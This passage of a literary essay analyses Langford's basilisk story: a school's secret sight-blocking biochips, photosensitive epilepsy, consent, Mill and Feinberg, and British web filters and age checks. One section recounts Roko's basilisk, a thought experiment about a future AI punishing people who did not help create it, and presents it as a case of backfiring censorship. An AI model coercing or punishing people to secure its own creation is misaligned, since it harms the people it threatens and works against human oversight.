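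The school would have to care about this distinction. A pupil who had learned only to distrust pictures would go about with her eyes half shut, little better off than she was with the biochip.

### Pictures that cause seizures

Flashing pictures are a closer match for the Trembler, because they can harm viewers whatever they depict. In December 1997, an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* included a few seconds of red and blue light alternating about twelve times a second. Several hundred children went to hospital, according to *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026). *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* puts the number who had seizures at 685. It was the first seizure for 76% of the patients, according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*. The school could have kept Harry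 away from the Trembler by checking his medical record, but checking for past seizures would have missed most of these patients.

The authorities dealt with the danger by changing the pictures. Guidelines now restrict flashes faster than three a second, flashing areas larger than a quarter of the screen, and certain colour changes and moving patterns. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* notes that seizures attributed to television fell in Japan after it adopted such rules. The paper's two patients had reacted to novelty pens with flashing lights. They did well when treated with valproic acid, an anti-seizure drug, and changes to their visual surroundings, rather than with more exposure to the pens.

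Photosensitivity also doesn't usually wear off by itself. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* cites a study in which 70% of people were still photosensitive at long-term follow-up. Exposure to the flicker of everyday life evidently hadn't cured most of them, though some will have avoided the worst of it. According to the same review, photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25, which is another reason to doubt that Jonathan's youth protected him.

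Some people look at flashing lights on purpose, because a strobe seen through closed eyelids produces vivid geometric hallucinations. Schwartzman, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings*, collected safety records from four laboratories and two companies. The laboratories reported no seizures in studies with roughly a thousand participants, but they had admitted only adults and turned away anyone with a history of epilepsy. Schwartzman and colleagues decline to estimate from these records how often strobes cause seizures, and the story's six children in a storeroom are far too few to support such an estimate. They recommend a cautious, monitored first exposure, similar to the school's two-second showing, but as a safety precaution that still needs to be evaluated, not as a way of building resistance.

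### Resisting a picture and resisting an argument

McGuire's students resisted the attack because they had already read a refutation of it. Students who saw the attack without a refutation believed the advice less. Staring at the Trembler is more like the second case, because the picture contains no claim to rebut. A viewer also can't disbelieve the Parrot the way a reader can disbelieve a headline.

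Research on seizures avoids this problem, but it concerns a susceptible minority, whereas the Trembler incapacitates whole crowds. Even if doctors can't train a photosensitive brain to tolerate flicker, an ordinary brain might still learn to tolerate a basilisk.

Whitcutt describes a BLIT as a problem that the brain can't ignore. On that account, the club's practice might teach the brain to drop such a problem before it does any damage, much as a user interrupts a stuck program. Unlike a refutation of one particular argument, that skill might carry over from the Trembler to the Parrot. Langford doesn't say that this happens, and no research shows that real brains can do it.

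If a second mild BLIT exists, the school could test for carry-over without showing anyone the Parrot, by comparing how long practised and unpractised volunteers withstand the milder image. Whitcutt never answered Khalid's question about milder BLITs, and Harry's seizure suggests that even this test would not be safe.

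## Secrecy, consent and control

Until somebody shows that children can be protected from lethal images through practice, the school has a strong reason to keep blacking out the streets. But it also hides the blocking from the pupils, and it uses the biochips to discipline them by blacking out corridors where it doesn't want them to go. Ms Fortmayne speaks only of protection, a word that fits only the blocking of lethal images.

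### What the danger doesn't justify

The biochip would black out a child's view of the street just as well if she knew about it, whether or not she approved. The Parrot's deadliness therefore doesn't justify the school's secrecy, and Ms Fortmayne never gives another reason for it.

She may want to spare small children a fright, but the adults already tell them that the dark has something to do with terrorists, and what they keep back might reassure them. A better reason for secrecy is that a pupil who knew about the chips might try to switch off his own or somebody else's. The chips take new settings by radio, and half of Whitcutt's class seem to write their own computer programs. The school should guard whatever codes the radio link uses, but it could still admit that the chips exist, just as everybody knows that bank cards have PINs even though the PINs themselves are secret.

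Whitcutt's excuse is that the subject is "a bit of a complicated issue" and that pupils hear about it when they are a little older. This is reasonable for five-year-olds but less convincing for Jonathan's class, which is studying trigonometry and has just heard about Gödel and Turing.

The blacked-out corridors are harder to defend. The one we see leads to a storeroom of paper and battered textbooks, and if there were a safety reason for hiding it, Ms Fortmayne could have said so when Khalid complained. She chooses not to hear him, and the narration suggests that she may have a biochip of her own that filters out rebellious remarks. A school may keep children out of its storerooms, but most do it with a rule or a lock, and a pupil who objects to a lock can at least see what is stopping him. Jonathan's friends know that the black corridors are out of bounds, but not that the school enforces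 the rule by altering their sight.

Using darkness to exclude pupils is also poor discipline. A lock would have kept the Shudder Club out, but the darkness gave its members a meeting place that other children couldn't see into, and something to investigate. By using the chips for something petty, the school made it easier for pupils to discover their more important purpose.

### Whitcutt changes the subject

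When Khalid asks in the maths lesson whether some BLITs only "jolt you a bit", Whitcutt stares at him for nearly five seconds, says "Quite" and goes back to the cosine. Harry, whose question started the digression, is also in the room, at least two days before his first club meeting.

If Whitcutt had said that such an image exists, that it throws people into convulsions, and that it is especially dangerous to anyone prone to fits, the club would have recognised its picture at once. Khalid might have handed it in, and if he hadn't, Harry might have stayed away. We can't be sure Harry would have, because Langford doesn't say whether he knows, as Ms Fortmayne does, that he is a borderline epileptic.

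The school could reply that a straight answer would have reached the whole class. Some children who heard of a picture that gives a violent jolt and hardly ever kills would go looking for one, as the existence of the Shudder Club shows. Worse, a child who believes that some basilisks are safe has a reason to look at the next sheet of paper, which may be the Parrot.

That seems to me a good reason for caution in front of a class, but it doesn't excuse his failure to follow up in the days afterward. Whitcutt says later that Khalid's question was either very intelligent or "very incriminating", so he had noticed it. He could have kept the boy behind for two minutes and asked what he had seen. Instead he left the club believing that its own picture was safe, the belief the school had most reason to fear.

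### A ban that made a post famous

LessWrong, the forum whose members argued about training people to handle dangerous ideas, has also censored discussion. In July 2010 a member called Roko posted an argument, later known as Roko's basilisk, that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it. If he was right, reading the post could itself put someone at risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the site, deleted the post and banned discussion of it. He explained in an angry reply that thinking about such threats in detail was what might give an AI a motive to carry them out, and that anyone clever enough to invent one should keep quiet about it.

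The ban lasted until October 2015, and in that time the idea reached many people who had never visited LessWrong. David Auerbach introduced it to readers of the online magazine Slate in 2014 as "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The deletion had added to the idea's appeal because it suggested that the site's founder believed the argument. Members who knew better couldn't properly discuss it on their own site.

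Yudkowsky gave a fuller account on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct, but that it seemed close to other ideas that might be harmful and could do nobody any good. He was shocked that somebody who believed he had found such an idea would promptly publish it. He regretted not making clear that shouting at Roko did not mean agreeing with him.

This story is weak evidence that suppression backfires, although people often tell it to make that point. A successfully suppressed idea would not be famous enough to mention. The story does show the trouble with a ban that everyone can see. The school's secrecy about the chips is much less conspicuous, since a pupil who has never heard of biochips won't notice that nobody discusses them. Whitcutt's long look was more like the ban, because he made it obvious that Khalid's question mattered and then gave him nothing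 to help him deal with the answer.

### British filters and age checks

A filter meant to protect children has blocked Langford's own website. On 21 December 2013 he reported in Ansible's *2013 Log* (2013) that the mobile network O2 had put up a page where anyone could check a website's status. His site was blocked under "parental control", as were those of The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, its publisher, the next World Science Fiction Convention and, to his delight, the tax office. He linked to a post on the encyclopedia's site, whose title File 770 gives as "SF Encyclopedia – unsuitable for under-18s?"

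The title was a little unfair to O2. Open Rights Group's *O2 18+*, a wiki page kept by a British digital-rights campaign, shows that the company ran two systems. One was a default filter against adult material, which customers had to ask O2 to remove. The other was an optional list of approved sites for children under 12, which left out Langford's site. In its answer of 24 December, O2 said that parents had to opt in to the list, and that a missing site might not fit any of the approved topics, which ranged from crafts to pop groups.

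O2 also excluded news sites and blogs, because their contents change and might become unsuitable. The school treats the street the same way, and both policies shut out good things along with the bad. O2's approved list let children visit McDonald's website but not that of the counselling service ChildLine, according to Open Rights Group's *O2 Parental Control*. The Independent's *O2 changes porn filter after charity sites blocked* reported that the list also excluded the website of Claire Perry, the MP who had campaigned for filters.

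The ordinary adult-content filters made more serious mistakes. Open Rights Group's *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms*, whose figures run to 2018, describes a tool that had indexed more than 35 million websites and listed over 760,000 as blocked. Since 2017 people had used it 1,881 times to ask providers to unblock a site, and the group counted over 1,300 successful complaints. The unblocked sites included 98 for counselling, support and mental health. Filters had also blocked at least 59 sites for people suffering domestic violence or sexual abuse, and 14 of those were still blocked.

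The successful complaints come to less than 0.2% of the blocked sites, but that isn't an error rate, because hardly anyone had checked the others. An official working group reported in 2015 that no website owner had complained through the channel provided. Open Rights Group thinks this is largely because owners didn't know a filter was blocking them. The school could likewise mistake its pupils' lack of complaints about their biochips for evidence that nothing was wrong.

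The filters also spread beyond their original purpose. Politicians talked mostly about pornography, but the group found that the blocked categories included alcohol, drugs, religion and politics. A website owner who discovered the block could object. BBFC's *Mobile Content* explains that the film classification board reviews disputed cases on mobile networks. Khalid, by contrast, can appeal only to Ms Fortmayne, the person he is complaining about.

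Britain has since required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, under the Online Safety Act 2023. Since July 2025 the Act has also required many social media services to keep children away from pornography and from material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Ofcom, the regulator, argues that the checks turn children away. In a monitoring study reported in its *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026), 8% of the children aged 8 to 14 visited pornography services, and half of those children reached only sites with checks. Of all the visits, 87% lasted less than thirty seconds.

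In a note, Ofcom gives a less comfortable possible explanation for the short visits. Some children may have been moving quickly from site to site to find one without a check. They had a fair chance of finding one, since almost half of the services they visited had none, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). In October 2026 the regulator found no significant change in the share of children encountering harmful content of all kinds during the first nine months of the new duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Both findings can be true, because a check can keep a child out of one pornography site while the rest of what she sees online stays much the same.

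An age check is also visible, so a child who encounters one learns that it is hiding something. If that leads some children to look elsewhere, it is a little evidence for the school's worry about telling pupils too much. But a pupil who learned about her biochip would still have it, whereas the children in the study could try another website.

### Who agreed to the implants

Ms Fortmayne answers the charge of unfairness by saying that the parents had a choice and agreed. Jonathan thinks at once of the quarrel he overheard: "Mine didn't both agree". Langford doesn't say how the school settles such cases, whether one signature is enough, or what the parents were choosing between. In a city where a poster can kill, a parent who dislikes implants may feel she has no real alternative.

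Ms Fortmayne says the parents accepted "this protection", and nobody mentions telling them about the corridors. If the school described the chips as a defence against basilisks, they consented to the blocking, and perhaps to keeping it secret, but not to a new way of enforcing school rules.

The usual philosophical defence of liberty doesn't help the children much. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. But Mill applied this only to people "in the maturity of their faculties". He excluded children because they still need care, and so need protection from their own actions as well as from outside injury.

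Mill's example of the unsafe bridge comes close to the story. If a man is about to cross it and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, we should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child or in no state to think. Adults in Langford's world know the risk of walking the streets and decide for themselves whether to take it. Mill would not object to denying children that choice.

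His reason for the exception doesn't cover everything the school hides. Hiding a storeroom protects nobody from injury, so the school would have to defend the dark corridors as part of the children's education. Mill thought society should use its great power over the young to make them capable of rational conduct as adults. Ms Fortmayne's pupils get a lecture, two seconds of the Trembler and full control of their chips, all at about the time they leave, so they have had no practice in deciding when it is safe to look.

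In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), Joel Feinberg describes rights that a child can't yet use but that adults must hold in trust until she can. His example is a baby's right to walk down the pavement. A two-month-old can't exercise this right, but someone who cut off her legs would already be violating it, because she could then never exercise it.

The blocking does well by this standard, because a dead child has no future to keep open and the biochip only delays seeing the street. Much depends on whether the delay does lasting damage. When Jonathan first sees the rooftops, he can't take them in at once and has to make sense of the view a little at a time. He seems to manage within moments, but a child who had never learned to make sense of a distant view would have lost an ability that changing the chip's settings couldn't restore. Langford also doesn't mention removing the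 chips. Leavers control their own, but each chip still accepts instructions by radio, and it is hard to call their future open when there are so many terrorists who might try to send those instructions.

Secrecy is harder to justify, because Feinberg's trustee looks after something that belongs to the child and would normally tell her about it as she became able to understand. The school could also hand over control in stages. British rules already distinguish between ages. O2's list was for under-12s, the age checks are for under-18s, and the government plans to keep under-16s off some social media from spring 2027. Ms Fortmayne could tell pupils about the chips at eleven, lift the darkness in the corridors immediately and keep it in the streets until they leave school.

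### Experiments on people

Gary complains in her office that the school is "doing experiments on people". People in an experiment should give informed consent, be able to stop, and have someone competent watching for harm. The implants don't meet the first two conditions, since pupils can't refuse something they don't know about. We don't know whether the leavers may decline their two seconds of the Trembler, but they do get medical supervision.

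The club is more open but much less careful. Harry knew he was coming to an ordeal, and he could in principle have shut the ring binder. But his friends had been debating how his mathematical brain would react, apparently without telling him, and a boy who wants to join a secret society would find it hard to back out in front of its members. None of them knew what to do when he fell, and Heather first wondered about first aid for a bitten tongue.

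The word "experiment" is generous to the school in one respect, because an experimenter wants to know the result. Ms Fortmayne tells leavers that they are "specially privileged", which may mean that other children grow up without chips. If so, comparing the two groups would show how many lives the chips save, but nobody in the story mentions having made that comparison.

### A present

Jonathan gets his sight back because Whitcutt and Ms Fortmayne "had a talk". They call it a present, and he is overjoyed, but it is a strange present because they are giving him the use of his own eyes. They don't ask him first, and Whitcutt doesn't mention asking Jonathan's parents, one of whom may have wanted the protection very much.

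The gift also puts Jonathan at risk, because he can now see the places where a basilisk might be, and his teachers have only one previous survival as evidence that he would live through another. Shortly before, Ms Fortmayne told him that pupils may choose whether to take risks once they are old enough, but she takes this one for him while he is unconscious or nearly so. She also doesn't give him control of the chips, which she promises the leavers.

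The scene remains pleasant, but Langford puts a sour remark in the middle of it. Comparing the real sunset with those on video, Jonathan reflects that the screen, like much of the adult world, "lied by what it didn't tell you". He isn't angry, but he has understood that the darkness was the same kind of lie.

Whitcutt promises only that "they" will reassess the biochip programme, without saying who they are or whether they will consult any pupils. They might add training, tell children the truth sooner, or decide that one lucky boy changes nothing. Khalid still has no answer about the corridors. He and the others have signed the card that comes with the chocolate, and their own windows are still black, as far as we know.
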